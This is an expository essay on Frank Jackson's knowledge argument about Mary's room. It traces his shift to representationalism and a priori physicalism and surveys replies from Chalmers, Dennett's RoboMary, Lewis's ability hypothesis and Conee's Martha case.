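In the best-known attack on Jackson's position, *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, Block and Stalnaker (1999) argued that even ordinary facts about water and life do not follow a priori from the facts of microphysics. Since everyone agrees that water is physical, physicalism cannot require such deductions, so a physicalist need not worry if the facts about experience cannot be deduced either.

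Chalmers and Jackson replied together. They conceded that microphysics alone is not enough, and they added some further information:

- a statement that the world contains nothing beyond what the other information implies;
- a "you are here" marker that tells the thinker which person she is and what time it is;
- all the truths about what everyone's experiences are like.

They argued that all the ordinary truths about things like water follow a priori from this larger body of information. An ideal thinker could first work out the shape, mass, movement and composition of every large object, and how it would look and feel. She could then use her ordinary concepts to tell which of these objects were bodies of water.

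These additions deal with some of Block and Stalnaker's examples. In one, a woman who knows nothing about molecules receives a complete physical theory and a microphysical description of water boiling. She cannot tell that the description is of boiling, because for all she knows she lives somewhere like Twin Earth. Chalmers and Jackson answered that she lacks only the information about where she is. In another example, a non-physical "ghost heat" plays the same role as molecular motion, so there are two kinds of heat. The statement that the world contains nothing further excludes this possibility.

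Block and Stalnaker also argued that nobody can define "water" in microphysical terms. Chalmers and Jackson agreed, but denied that the deduction needs a definition. They used an example from Edmund Gettier, in which Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Readers can tell that Smith's belief is true and justified but is not knowledge, although philosophers have failed for decades to define knowledge. So people can apply a concept correctly to a fully described case without a definition or further evidence.

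Block and Stalnaker's most serious objection is that judgments like these may not be a priori. A person may make them from an armchair, but she is still influenced by what she has absorbed from her scientific culture, including a preference for simple theories. If scientists found two different liquids in the oceans, we might need that background knowledge, as well as the meaning of "water", to decide whether there were two kinds of water. Chalmers and Jackson replied that background knowledge can cause someone to have a certain concept without justifying the judgments she makes with it. We can decide how to apply our concepts to an imaginary world that is not simple, and the belief that the world is simple cannot justify those decisions, because it is false of that world.

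Thomas Polger finds this reply inadequate. In *H2O, 'Water', and Transparent Reduction*, he considers the statement that if H2O is the waterish stuff around here, then water is H2O. He points out that "waterish" here abbreviates an enormous description in the language of physics. The statement looks trivial as worded, but if a neutral symbol replaces "waterish", it is no longer obvious that anyone who understands "water" can see that the statement is true. Polger adds that Chalmers and Jackson have described one way to explain water in physical terms but have not shown that it is the only one. His first point has some force, although Chalmers and Jackson's ideal thinker does not have to recognise water directly from a list of particles, since she can first work out that there is a clear liquid in the lakes.

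In *Cosmic hermeneutics*, Byrne (1999) also opposed the claim that everything follows a priori from physics. According to Chalmers and Jackson, he objected that physics is unfinished, so we do not know the complete physical truth and cannot know what follows from it. They answered that any complete physics will describe where things are and how they move, and that their argument requires only this.

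Chalmers and Jackson may be right about water, but they included the truths about experience in the information from which they deduced everything else, and they explicitly took no side on whether those truths follow from physics. Their reply does undermine the claim that deduction fails everywhere, which would have made Mary's case look ordinary. If an a posteriori physicalist now says that a brain state is an experience of red, and that nobody could deduce this, the identity will be unlike any other we know, because the others can be deduced. Someone who knew enough about Samuel Clemens's life, for example, could work out that he was Mark Twain. Chalmers and Jackson argued that identities nobody could deduce would play the same part in our explanations as a dualist's basic laws linking brains and experiences. An a posteriori physicalist can accept this and still insist that they are identities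 rather than laws.

### Properties and words

In 2019 Jackson argued that a posteriori physicalism is not really a view about the nature of the mind. A physicalist believes that mental properties are physical properties. On this view, having an experience of red is a physical property. Every property a priori necessitates itself, since we can know by reasoning alone that whatever is square is square. So some physical property a priori necessitates having an experience of red. An a posteriori physicalist therefore cannot say that physical properties never a priori necessitate mental ones, only that sentences or thoughts about the physical do not a priori entail certain sentences or thoughts about the mental.

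Jackson thought this misses the point of the knowledge argument, which is that Mary in her room apparently does not know about a property that other people's states have when something looks red to them. Whether her books are in English or Greek makes no difference to that.

Some philosophers object that only sentences or concepts can stand in a priori relations, so it makes no sense to say that one property a priori necessitates another. Jackson answered that many people think we can know a priori whether an object can be two colours at once, and this is a question about objects and colours, not about words. His opponents do not have to win this dispute, because they can agree that the property necessitates itself and still say that Mary knows about it in one way and fails to recognise it when she meets it in another. Someone might similarly know a great deal about Eric Blair without realising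 that he is George Orwell. Jackson would call this changing the subject, but his opponents think it explains why Mary seems to learn about a new property.

### The premise Jackson kept

In 1982 Jackson accepted two premises. The first was that if physicalism is true, Mary could deduce what it is like to see red. The second was that she could not deduce it. After he became a physicalist, he kept the first and concluded that the second must be false. Chalmers still accepts both, and because he and Jackson agreed on the first, they could write a paper together in 2001 about what physicalism requires. A posteriori physicalists accept the second premise and reject the first. Jackson's change of mind gave them no support, because he still agreed with the dualists about what a physicalist has to believe.

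It also left him with the less intuitive of the two physicalist positions. Kıymaz (2020) argues in *A Priori Physicalism and the Knowledge Argument* that a priori physicalists have to convince the rest of us that the deduction is possible, and that they have failed. Jackson accepted part of this burden, concluding in "Mind and Illusion" that a satisfactory physicalist answer must show how the nature of colour experience could be deduced a priori from the physical facts.

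Jackson did not think anybody had to carry out the deduction. The location of the universe's centre of gravity follows a priori from the masses and positions of all its parts, and we know this even though we could never collect the figures or do the calculation. But we understand how masses and positions determine the centre of gravity, and nobody has a similar understanding of how facts about neurons could determine what red is like. Jackson hoped to provide one by arguing that an experience of red is a way of representing things.

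## How does Jackson explain away the sense that Mary learns a new fact?

Jackson thinks Mary seems to learn a new fact because she is under an illusion about her own experience. When she sees a tomato, she notices a striking redness and assumes her lectures left this property out. In Jackson's view, her experience represents the tomato as having a property, and could do so even if nothing had that property. So noticing the redness does not show her that the world contains something her lectures left out.

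In "Mind and Illusion", Jackson said that physicalists have two things to explain. One is why seeing red seems so different from boiling, which you can work out if you know that heated water molecules speed up until they escape from one another. The other is why Mary's knowledge seems to have a gap if it was really complete. Jackson attributed both to the same illusion. He thought that it also leads people to believe there could be creatures physically just like us but without consciousness, although he did not argue for this in the paper.

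### Looking for the experience and finding the tomato

Anyone looking at a ripe tomato can try to attend to the experience of seeing it instead of to the tomato. The philosopher G. E. Moore tried this with the colour blue and reported that "all we can see is the blue". He wrote that the rest of the sensation is "as if it were diaphanous", in a passage that Stoljar quotes in *The Argument from Diaphanousness*. We seem to look straight through it. Philosophers call this feature of experience diaphanousness or transparency.

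According to Jackson, the redness of an experience of a red tomato is the redness that the tomato seems to have. When someone's vision is blurred, the things she sees appear blurred, and an experience of movement is an experience of something that seems to be moving. Jackson compared this with David Hume's observation that whenever we look for the self, we find its experiences instead. Similarly, when we look for the qualities of an experience, we find the apparent qualities of tomatoes and other objects.

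Jackson took diaphanousness for granted because he thought the case for it was widely accepted and especially appealing for colour. The doubts he knew of mostly concerned bodily sensations. For instance, how much someone dislikes a pain is arguably part of how the pain feels.

### Two accounts of the redness

Suppose someone hallucinates a red tomato on an empty table. She seems to see something red, but nothing on the table is red, so it is puzzling what the redness belongs to.

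One answer is that she is aware of a mental object, called a sense datum, which really is red and round. On this view, every visual experience consists of an act of awareness and a sense datum, whose properties determine what the experience is like. Moore understood diaphanousness this way, as did Jackson when he defended sense data in his book *Perception* (1977).

The other answer is that nothing red is there, either on the table or in her mind. Her experience represents that there is a red tomato in front of her, and it is mistaken. Jackson came to accept this view, which he associated with the American philosopher Gilbert Harman. He distinguished instantiated properties, which something actually has, from intensional properties. An intensional property is one that a belief, an experience or a picture represents something as having, whether or not anything has it. When people call an experience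 "red" or "square", Jackson argued, they are describing how things would have to be for the experience to be correct.

Jackson gave up sense data because he thought they could not explain how experiences represent anything. If you hold up a paint sample to show a friend what colour you remember a door being, she can't learn the door's colour from the sample alone. You might be showing her that colour, the one colour you are sure it wasn't, or its complement, by a rule you both follow. Similarly, being aware of a red object in one's mind would not by itself represent that there is anything red in the outside world. But seeing a tomato does represent this, and Jackson took it as axiomatic that every sensory experience represents things as being some way.

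Someone could accept this and still think that experiences have other qualities. Jackson agreed that they have some, since an experience might take place in Alaska without representing that it does. But he denied that any such quality contributes to what the experience is like. He gave two arguments for representationalism, the view that the phenomenal character of an experience is a matter of how it represents things as being.

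His first argument was that phenomenal character never changes without a change in what the experience represents. If an experience of red becomes slightly brighter, it represents something as a slightly brighter red. One proposed exception is a square standing on its corner, which can look like a tilted square or an upright diamond, although its apparent shape and orientation are the same in both cases. Jackson replied that in one case we see the figure as symmetrical about a line through its corners, and in the other about a line parallel to its sides. For most other proposed exceptions he relied on answers by Michael Tye and Alex Byrne, so his argument depends on theirs being right.

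His second argument compared experiences with maps. On a weather map, the gap between two lines represents a change in air pressure, and we can describe the gap without mentioning the weather. But if you try to describe your experience of a round, red object, you end up describing a round, red object. Jackson concluded that the qualities of an experience are all qualities that it represents. But this contrast between maps and experiences holds only for descriptions that people can give by attending to their own experiences. A neuroscientist could describe the relevant brain state without mentioning anything red, and a physicalist like Jackson thinks that this brain state is the experience.

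### Representing something that does not exist

A physicalist must accept that some people believe in fairies, and that these people represent the world as containing non-physical beings, although there are none. Jackson thought that a physicalist could treat redness in the same way. If a dualist insists that the redness of seeing red has no place in a purely physical world, a physicalist can reply that, in that case, our experiences represent a non-physical property that nothing has. Jackson admitted that he had once insisted on the dualist's claim himself, and he now called doing so "tub-thumping".

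Applied to Mary, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. The redness that Mary notices when she sees a tomato is a property that her experience represents the tomato as having.
2. An experience can represent a property that nothing has.
3. So when Mary notices the redness, it does not follow that anything has a property that her lectures left out.

Two people looking at red things have experiences that are correct under the same conditions, and both are in states that represent things in that way. Jackson thought that physicalists could accept both similarities.

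Jackson told Garvey that the knowledge argument treats Mary like someone who thinks she knows every kind of dog, then turns a corner, sees a completely different one and has to add it to her list. In a 2007 chapter, quoted in *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), he wrote that the key question is whether Mary's new experience gives her a reason to add to the properties she believes things have. He thought it did not. Someone who only dreamed about an unfamiliar kind of dog would have no reason to add it to her list, even though her dream represented one.

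But Mary is awake, and people usually believe that things are as they look. If a tomato seems to her to have a new property, she will naturally conclude that it has one. In the same interview, Jackson said that a physicalist can answer this in two ways. Mary's experience may represent a physical property she already knew about, though not under the name "red", or it may represent a property that nothing has, in which case colour is an illusion. Either way, a physicalist still has to explain why so many people think redness could not be physical.

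### Why redness seems non-physical

In his 1998 postscript, Jackson suggested that people are misled by how quickly they get certain information. To find out whether the weather in Chicago is typical for the time of year, or whether a drug slows the progress of a disease, you have to collect a good deal of information and put it together. Facts like these, about how things are related or what they do, usually take work to discover. An object's intrinsic properties, the ones it has regardless of how it is related to anything else, are usually easier to find out about. You can see at a glance that something is round, but it takes longer to discover that it is the second largest object in the room.

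Jackson proposed that sensory experience provides complicated information about relations and functions unusually quickly, as quickly as a glance provides information about shape. As a result, people take it to be information about something intrinsic. Since it is obviously not information about anything's intrinsic physical nature, it seems to be about something more than the physical. He thought this was why people believe Mary learns something new about the world.

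In 1998 Jackson took the information to be about what is happening inside us, but in "Mind and Illusion" he took it to be about the things around us. There he considered the theory that colour vision evolved to help animals find food. If this is right, edible things share something in the way they reflect light that distinguishes them from the surrounding forest. This shared feature is hard to specify, unlike the obvious one that square tables share. Similarly, people immediately recognise the acceptable ways of pronouncing an English word, but programmers trying to make computers understand speech found it hard to specify what unites them. Colour vision detects such hidden patterns instantly, so a tomato seems to have a simple and obvious surface property. No physical property of the tomato is both simple and obvious, so people conclude that redness is non-physical.

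This explains how people could believe that redness is non-physical even if physicalism is true. But speed can't be the whole explanation, because people recognise faces and spoken words just as quickly, and nobody thinks that a familiar face has a non-physical property. The difference may be that we can pick out a face's nose and chin separately, whereas a patch of red does not seem to have parts that make it red. If so, the apparent simplicity of colour matters at least as much as how quickly we see it.

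### Could Mary deduce what an experience represents?

Jackson also needed to show how someone could, in principle, deduce from the physical facts what seeing red is like. If seeing red is a way of representing things, Mary would have to deduce that a person's brain is in a state that represents things in that way.

The fuel gauge in a car is a simple example of how physical facts can determine what something represents. As Jackson wrote in "Physicalism and the A Priori", the gauge carries information about the petrol in the tank because its pointer moves as the amount of petrol changes. Philosophers disagree about the details, such as how reliable the connection has to be, but in any case someone could describe the relevant facts without using the concept of information.

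Jackson expected an account of mental representation to use similar materials. One proposal is that a brain state represents whatever it regularly varies with, and another is that it represents whatever causes it in the right way. On a third, which appeals to natural selection, a state might represent ripe fruit because it evolved by helping animals find ripe fruit. Mary could know all about these matters in her room. In "Mind and Illusion", Jackson conceded that nobody had a satisfactory analysis of representation, or could say exactly what an experience of red represents things as being like, but he claimed that all the likely analyses would use facts that someone could deduce from physics. He still felt that the redness itself could not be deduced from a physical description, but he attributed this feeling to the old confusion between the properties an experience represents and the properties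 something actually has.

These theories of representation do not fit easily with the view that colour is an illusion. If nothing has ever been red, no brain state has ever varied with redness or been caused by it, so it is hard to see how any brain state came to represent it. People can imagine fairies by combining ideas of things they have met, such as wings and small people, but redness does not seem to be made of anything simpler. The difficulty disappears if colours are physical properties of objects, as Jackson later maintained.

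### What distinguishes seeing from believing

People can represent a tomato as red without having an experience of red. With your eyes shut, you may remember that there is a red tomato in front of you, or someone may tell you so, or the thought may come to you and you may decide to believe it. Some people with blindsight can say what is in front of them with surprising accuracy, although they feel they are guessing. If experience is just representation, Jackson had to explain why it feels different from these other states.

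Jackson rejected the idea that an experience is a representation with a separate sensation added. If it were, the sensation could change while the representation stayed the same, and he had already argued that this never happens.

Other representationalists, including Tye, say that beliefs involve concepts but experiences do not. A person can see a very specific shade, say red-17, without having a name for it or being able to remember it later. They infer that she has no concept of red-17, even though her experience represents it. Jackson replied that she does have the concept while she is looking at the shade, and that when someone tells her its name, she only learns a word for something she already grasps. Learning what physicists mean by "charm", by contrast, requires a new concept. He added that even if beliefs did need concepts that experiences do not, this would show that beliefs have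 something extra, when the problem is to find something extra in experiences.

Jackson's own proposal, which follows David Armstrong's general approach, is that sensory representation has five special features:

- It is rich. Vision represents the colour, shape, location, size, orientation and movement of things all together.
- It is inextricably rich. A sentence can mention a ball's colour and leave out its shape, but no one can see the shape of a ball without seeing some colour, if we count black, white and grey as colours. Similarly, no one can feel an object's shape without feeling some texture or temperature.
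- It is immediate. Someone who reads that there is a tomato in the next room first has to see marks on a piece of paper. Immediacy can come with practice. A person who explores a hole with a stick starts by noticing how the stick feels in her hand, but eventually she just feels the shape of the object at the bottom.
- It represents things as affecting us. We hear a sound as coming from behind us, and when we touch a table we feel it in contact with our skin.
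- It has a distinctive effect on our beliefs. Armstrong had analysed perception as acquiring a disposition to believe something. But in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and people who know about the illusion are not even inclined to believe that the lines are unequal. Jackson's view was that an experience, together with what someone already believes, determines what she will believe next.

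Jackson held that any state with all of these features has phenomenal character, so "we get the phenomenology for free". Other ways of representing a tomato lack at least one of the features. Someone reading a note about a tomato represents it only by way of the note, and a person with blindsight who correctly guesses that something is red presumably does not represent a whole detailed scene. In her room, Mary has sensory experiences of black, white and grey things and many beliefs about red ones. When she gets out, she has her first sensory experience that represents something as red. Jackson thought that knowing what this kind of experience is like meant being able to recognise, remember and imagine it.

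To make the proposal more plausible, Jackson asked his readers to turn a written account of a football match into a mental picture. The report may say only that someone scored the winning goal. To picture it, you have to give the scorer a size, a position on the field and a shirt colour, and give the ball a path. You cannot picture his size without picturing where he is. As you fill in the details, the thought becomes more like an experience. This supports the idea that richness matters, but it doesn't show that the five features are sufficient, since a reader who already thinks that mental images involve qualia will say that the qualia came along with the details.

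The 2007 chapter shows why Jackson needed something like the five features. According to Closer to Truth's *Jackson's Representationalism and the Knowledge Argument*, he distinguished a weak version of representationalism, on which experience is essentially representational, from a strong version, on which what an experience is like depends only on how it represents things. He thought diaphanousness supports moving from the weak version to the strong one. But a belief can represent exactly what an experience does, so the strong version needs a qualification. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that Jackson added one a few passages later, saying that an experience's nature depends both on what it represents and on its representing this in the way distinctive of perception.

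### Is the tomato really red?

In "Mind and Illusion", Jackson did not decide whether anything is coloured. He wrote that if our experiences represent tomatoes as having a simple property that nothing has, we should perhaps say that nothing is red. A more moderate view is that our experiences are partly mistaken, but objects have complicated physical properties that are close enough to what we see that we can call those properties colours.

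He was still undecided when he spoke to Garvey. "On Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays I go for the illusion view," he said. On other days he thought an experience of red represents real similarities and differences in how objects interact with light. When something looks red, we see it as very like blood and very unlike the sky, and as closer to pink things than to black ones. He would leave it mostly to physics to discover whether objects' surfaces really are related in this way, and would call colour a useful illusion if they are not.

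By 2019, Jackson held that colours are real and as objective as shapes (*How to be an objectivist about colour*). He regarded the variability of colour vision as the strongest objection to this view and argued that representationalists can answer it.

Another difficulty, which Jackson explained in *Colour for representationalists*, is saying which physical properties colours could be. It seems obvious that redness is whatever makes things look red in normal conditions, which might be a reflectance profile, meaning the proportion of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength. It seems equally obvious that redness is the property that something looks to have when it looks red. But a tomato does not look to have a particular reflectance profile, and most people who can see that it is red have never heard of reflectance profiles.

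In an interview for The Montréal Review, *Frank Jackson* (Sobrado, 2025), Jackson explained that we learn colour words by attaching them to properties that our experiences represent surfaces as having. These properties are positions in a space whose dimensions are hue, saturation and lightness. A pink surface, for instance, lies between a red one and a white one. Reflectance profiles occupy these positions, but the similarities between them are very hard to see from a graph, which is why a physical description seems to leave colour out. Jackson thought it better to say that the brain discovers similarities that were already there than to say, as neuroscientists sometimes do, that it invents colours.

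On this view, Mary already knew about the property her new experience represents. In her room she could find a tomato's position in the space by a long calculation from its reflectance profile, and outside she can find it by looking. Jackson no longer thought it an illusion that tomatoes are red or lemons yellow. In his view, the only mistake is to think that seeing yellow acquaints people with a different kind of property from those optics describes.

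This is a better answer than saying that colour is an illusion, since it gives our experiences something real to represent. But it depends on suitable similarities between surfaces. Two surfaces with very different reflectance profiles can look exactly the same colour, so the similarities must be ones that eyes like ours respond to. It is debatable whether that makes colours as objective as shapes.

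### Recognising how things look

In the same conversation, Jackson used familiar examples to show how people confuse properties of their experiences with properties those experiences represent. A patient may tell her doctor that a pain is moving down her arm, but nobody thinks the pain literally travels. We describe the experience of seeing an approaching ball by saying that something is coming towards us, although the experience is not doing so.

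Jackson explained this with the Müller-Lyer illusion. It makes sense to ask whether one line looks 10 or 20 per cent longer than the other, because the question is about how long the lines would have to be for the experience to be correct. It would make no sense to ask about the length of the experience itself. Jackson thought that people who talk about the redness of an experience are likewise describing how something would have to be for the experience to be correct.

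Jackson also gave a new account of what it is like to see red. In 2003 he had said that a representation with the five features has phenomenal character, but in 2025 he said that a person must also recognise how her experience is representing things. A tennis player reaching for a drop shot, for example, relies on many perceptual experiences that she is unaware of. On this view, to know what seeing red is like, a person has to be aware that something looks red to her. She becomes aware of this directly, just as she recognises a face or feels that her knees are bent without looking in a mirror.

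In 2007 Jackson stressed that the redness Mary notices is not a property of her experience. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found this extremely puzzling, because representing something as red seems to be a property of an experience. Jackson's emphasis had changed by 2019, when he argued against a posteriori physicalism and treated the experience of red as a matter of having a real, physical property. His later view therefore allows that Mary's new state has properties, but it depends on the claim that she could have deduced them in her room. Torin Alter and other critics dispute that claim.

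Sobrado pressed Jackson on whether representationalists deny that experiences are like anything. Jackson said he did not deny it and was only offering a view of what it consists in. He argued that representation must be able to capture what an experience is like, because our beliefs and memories about what experiences are like drive the debate, and beliefs and memories are representations. But this shows only that we can represent what an experience is like. It does not show that what an experience is like consists in representation, just as our having beliefs about volcanoes does not make volcanoes representations.

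Jackson has continued to defend his answer. In *The Knowledge Argument Meets Representationalism about Colour Experience*, a chapter in a 2019 collection, he compared Mary's leaving the room to watching colour films after black-and-white ones, and argued that a satisfying physicalist reply must start from the nature of her new experiences. In *Does Representationalism Offer a Reply to the Knowledge Argument?* (2024), he agreed with Alter that physicalists should be a priori physicalists but rejected Alter's criticism of representationalism.

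Even so, when Sobrado asked whether the old worry about experience ever came back, Jackson said that he still felt the force of his earlier views and sometimes had to remind himself of the case for representationalism. If he is right that the knowledge intuition comes from an illusion, this is not surprising, since the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to people who have measured them. A dualist would also expect him to feel this pull, but would say it persists because the intuition is true.

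## If Mary learns no new fact, what does she gain?

Mary changes in some way when she first sees a tomato, and even Jackson's later account of the illusion does not settle how. Physicalists who deny that she learns a fact missing from her lectures have suggested that she gains nothing she could not have had in her room, that she gains abilities, or that she becomes directly familiar with a quality.

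### The blue banana

Dennett imagines that Mary's captors try to trick her on the day of her release by showing her a bright blue banana. Most people expect her to think she is finding out what yellow looks like. Dennett believes she would notice the trick at once, because she knows exactly how blue and yellow things affect a human nervous system and can tell from her own reactions which colour she is seeing. She could also check her brain with a scanner, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

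Even if Dennett is right about the banana, Mary identifies the colour only after seeing it. Someone who has never eaten a durian can recognise one by its spikes and still learn something by tasting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar reply. When Mary works out that she is seeing blue, she can combine her earlier knowledge with her new experience and come to believe that the sky looks *this* way to other people. If she could not have believed this before, her earlier knowledge seems to have been incomplete.

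To answer this, Dennett has to show that Mary could know what blue is like before she sees it. He tried to show this in "What RoboMary Knows" with a story about a robot. RoboMary has black-and-white cameras but is otherwise built like other robots of her model, which see in colour. While she waits for colour cameras, she studies how the other robots respond to coloured things. She then writes a program that adds the right colours to the pictures from her own cameras, so nothing surprises her when the new ones arrive.

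Because RoboMary could be accused of cheating by giving herself colour experiences, Dennett described another version in which she cannot use her colour system. She builds a working model of herself with the colour system unlocked, shows the model a tomato and records the state it ends up in. She then puts herself into the same state, so although she has never seen red, she is now just as she would have been if she had.

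RoboMary first works out from the physical facts what state seeing a tomato would put her in, and then puts herself into that state. If she knows what red is like only after the second step, she did not deduce it. Jackson's surgeon, who gives Mary a false memory of seeing red, raises the same problem. The second step also requires suitable hardware. A scientist whose nervous system could not support any visual experience could presumably learn the same physics, but she could not put herself into the required state.

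Dennett would reject this distinction between knowing all about a state and knowing what it is like. Howard Robinson accused him of ignoring the difference between knowing how one would react to a colour and knowing what seeing it is like. Dennett answered that nobody had explained what the difference is. If an experience is just a set of reactions and dispositions to react, then someone who knows all of these has nothing left to learn. Beaton argues in *What RoboDennett still doesn't know* (2005) that this reasoning goes wrong by relying on Dennett's view that there is "no fact of the matter" about the nature of subjective experience. RoboMary will therefore convince only people who already accept that view, and they have little need of her.

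A more cautious physicalist can say only that we are in no position to judge, because our physical knowledge is incomplete and may lack the very facts from which Mary could deduce what red is like. Stoljar has defended this view, and Tom McClelland developed it into a dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes. If Jackson's supporters cannot give a reason to think that a completed science would not entail the facts about experience, we should not accept the knowledge argument. If they can, that reason would refute physicalism by itself, and we would not need Mary. But her story might still make that reason clear, just as a diagram can help someone understand a proof.

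Real cases do not help much. The psychologist Knut Nordby was an expert on colour vision who saw no colours, but unlike Mary, he knew only the science of his time.

### What most people think about Mary

Many philosophers doubt that Mary could do what Dennett describes, and most other people seem to share their doubt. *Who knows what Mary knew?* (Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner 2022), the survey already mentioned, presented a version of the story to members of the US public. Significantly more people than chance would produce, 82 per cent, thought that Mary in her room would not know what seeing red is like, and this intuition was common in every demographic group.

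The result does not refute Dennett, who expects people to have this intuition and thinks it comes from a failure of imagination. It also does not show that most people believe Mary lacks a fact. Lewis and Conee would have agreed that Mary in her room does not know what seeing red is like. They disagree with the early Jackson about what kind of knowledge she is missing, and the 82 per cent may include people who would side with any of the three.

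The psychologist Iris Berent has studied what people think Mary gains. In one of five experiments reported in *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology* (Berent, 2023), 57 participants compared Mary with Susan, an artist with an excellent practical understanding of colour who takes a crash course in the science. They rated how transformative each woman's new experience was and how likely it was to show up in a brain scan. They thought Mary's first sight of a red rose was transformative and would show up in her brain, but did not think either was true of what Susan learned. The more transformative they found an experience, the more likely they thought it was to appear in the scan.

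Berent concluded in *Consciousness isn't "hard"* (2024) that people regard what Mary gains as a new perception that belongs to her body, rather than as new knowledge of something non-physical. This counts against the idea that everyone impressed by the story is already a dualist. But a dualist can also expect Mary's experience to show up in a brain scan, since a dualist can think, as Jackson did in 1982, that brain events cause qualia. And because Berent asked how transformative the experience was, her results don't show whether participants thought Mary had learned a fact.

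### Lewis's argument for abilities

Nemirow holds that knowing what an experience is like is just knowing how to imagine it. Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, added the abilities to remember the experience and to recognise it when it comes again. Someone can read a great deal about riding a bicycle and still be unable to ride one, because riding is an ability, not a fact that the books left out. On this view, Mary's lectures failed to teach her what red is like for much the same reason.

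Lewis illustrated the idea with a machine that has two separate faculties, one for storing information and reasoning with it, and one for recognising patterns. When the machine meets a pattern, it makes a template, which it compares with whatever it meets later. It need not be able to make a template from a description. If it has a full description of a pattern it has never met, it has the information but lacks the ability to recognise the pattern. Mary may be like this machine, and seeing a tomato gives her the template.

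Lewis's main argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Either knowing what an experience is like is having these abilities, or it involves a special kind of information, which Lewis called phenomenal information.
2. If there is phenomenal information, physicalism is false.
3. The ability hypothesis is compatible with physicalism, and it explains everything that phenomenal information would explain.
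4. Therefore, we should prefer the ability hypothesis.

For Lewis, gaining information means ruling out possibilities, and the second step depends on this. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, a salty Australian spread, may think it could taste any of several ways. If tasting it gives her phenomenal information, she rules out all but one. Suppose Mary's first sight of a tomato does the same for her, although she already knows every physical fact. Then there were several possibilities that matched our world in every physical respect but differed in what seeing red is like, which a physicalist cannot accept.

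Many physicalists reject the first step because they think Mary might come to know an old fact in a new way, without ruling out any possibilities. The third step appeals to the ability hypothesis's compatibility with physicalism, which is a reason to prefer the hypothesis only for someone who already has reason to be a physicalist. So Lewis gave physicalists an answer to the knowledge argument, but he didn't give dualists much reason to believe it.

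### Jackson's objection, and why he changed his mind

Jackson replied to Lewis and Nemirow in "What Mary Didn't Know". He accepted that Mary gains abilities when she leaves the room. She can now imagine and remember seeing red, and she understands why her friends thought her so deprived. But he denied that these abilities are all she gains.

Jackson asked readers to suppose that Mary had once heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds, the view that we cannot know what other people experience, or whether they experience anything. When she sees a ripe tomato, she first thinks that she now knows more about what other people experience when they look at tomatoes. Then she remembers the lecture and worries that she is generalising wildly from one case. Eventually she decides that she does know, and that the sceptic is wrong. He argued that she can't have been worrying about her abilities,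 since she had these all along and never doubted them. He concluded that she was wondering whether she had gained factual knowledge about other people.

This is a good objection to the view that Mary gains only abilities, because she is asking a question and an ability is not an answer. But the answer need not be a fact she could not have known in her room. On Jackson's later view, she can wonder whether other people's experiences represent tomatoes the way hers do. This is a factual question, but if he is right, her lectures already gave her enough information to answer it.

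In "Mind and Illusion", Jackson said he had come to agree with Nemirow and Lewis about what happens to Mary. He reasoned that if there is no new property for her to become acquainted with, knowing what it is like to see red must have something to do with the new kind of representational state she is in. The obvious candidate was her ability to recognise, remember and imagine that state. He knew some people would insist that Mary learns that seeing red is like *this*, and he replied that, for a representationalist, "there is nothing suitable to be the referent of the demonstrative". The word "this" is supposed to pick out a redness that belongs to her experience, and Jackson thought there was no such thing.

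Jackson still disagreed with Lewis and Nemirow about how anyone could tell that the ability hypothesis was true. Without relying on representationalism, he wrote, "I cannot see how we could have known they were right". This is a reasonable complaint about Lewis's argument. If Mary seems to encounter a new property, a physicalist needs to explain why she is mistaken, and the fact that she also gains some abilities does not explain this.

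Jackson's point about "this" is less convincing. He agreed that Mary is in a new kind of state, so a critic can say "this" refers to that state, or to the way it represents things. Jackson could answer that Mary already knew about the state from her lectures. But then he would be saying she has a new way of thinking about something familiar, which is different from saying her thought is about nothing.

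The ability hypothesis also seems to conflict with Jackson's belief that Mary could deduce what seeing red is like, because nobody deduces an ability. Jackson avoided the conflict by separating two things people might mean by "what it is like". If they mean all the properties of seeing red, he thought Mary could in principle deduce them all. If they are asking what it is for Mary to know what seeing red is like, the answer is that she has certain abilities, which she could lack even after completing the deduction.

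Alter, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia's article, finds it unclear why representationalism led Jackson to the ability hypothesis. Jackson could have said that Mary's progress is an illusion and that she learns nothing, which would have fitted well with his view that she is mistaken about redness. But her new abilities are real, and he had admitted in 1986 that she would have them. Even if he had denied that she learns anything, he would have had to mention these abilities to describe how she changes. The choice between the two positions may therefore be partly about whether to call gaining an ability "learning".

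In his 2025 conversation with Sobrado, Jackson described what Mary gains a little differently. He said we have a "recognitional capacity" to tell how our experiences are representing things. Mary can use this capacity on experiences of red only after she leaves her room. Jackson added that when we recognise how an experience represents something, we thereby believe that it represents the thing that way.

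Lewis's view is similar, but he thought that knowing what an experience is like is just having the abilities. In Jackson's version, the ability is a way of acquiring beliefs, which can be true or false. Mary gains a new source of information, but she could in principle have already worked out the information she gets from it.

### Martha and the ability to imagine

Conee described a woman named Martha who can picture a shade she has never seen if it lies between two shades she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but someone tells her that it is midway between burgundy red and fire red, both of which she has seen. She can now imagine cherry red whenever she likes, but Conee argued that until she does, she does not know what it is like to see it. If he is right, a person can be able to imagine an experience without knowing what it is like.

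Conversely, it seems possible to know what an experience is like without having all three abilities. Conee and Alter describe a person who cannot imagine colours. While she is staring at something green, she surely knows what it is like to see green. Paul Raymont made a similar point about memory, since a person can know what an experience is like while she is having it for the first time and has nothing to remember. He also cited evidence that people can sometimes recognise a kind of visual experience they have never had. Raymont concluded that knowing what an experience is like cannot consist in having the three abilities together.

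Martha's case is less decisive if knowing what an experience is like comes in degrees. According to *Knowing what it's like* (2023), such knowledge ranges from approximate to exact, and Lewis had some knowledge of what Vegemite tastes like without ever tasting it, though most people would say he did not know. Martha may likewise have a fairly good idea of what cherry red is like before she pictures it. But picturing it still seems to improve her knowledge, even though she already had the ability to picture it.

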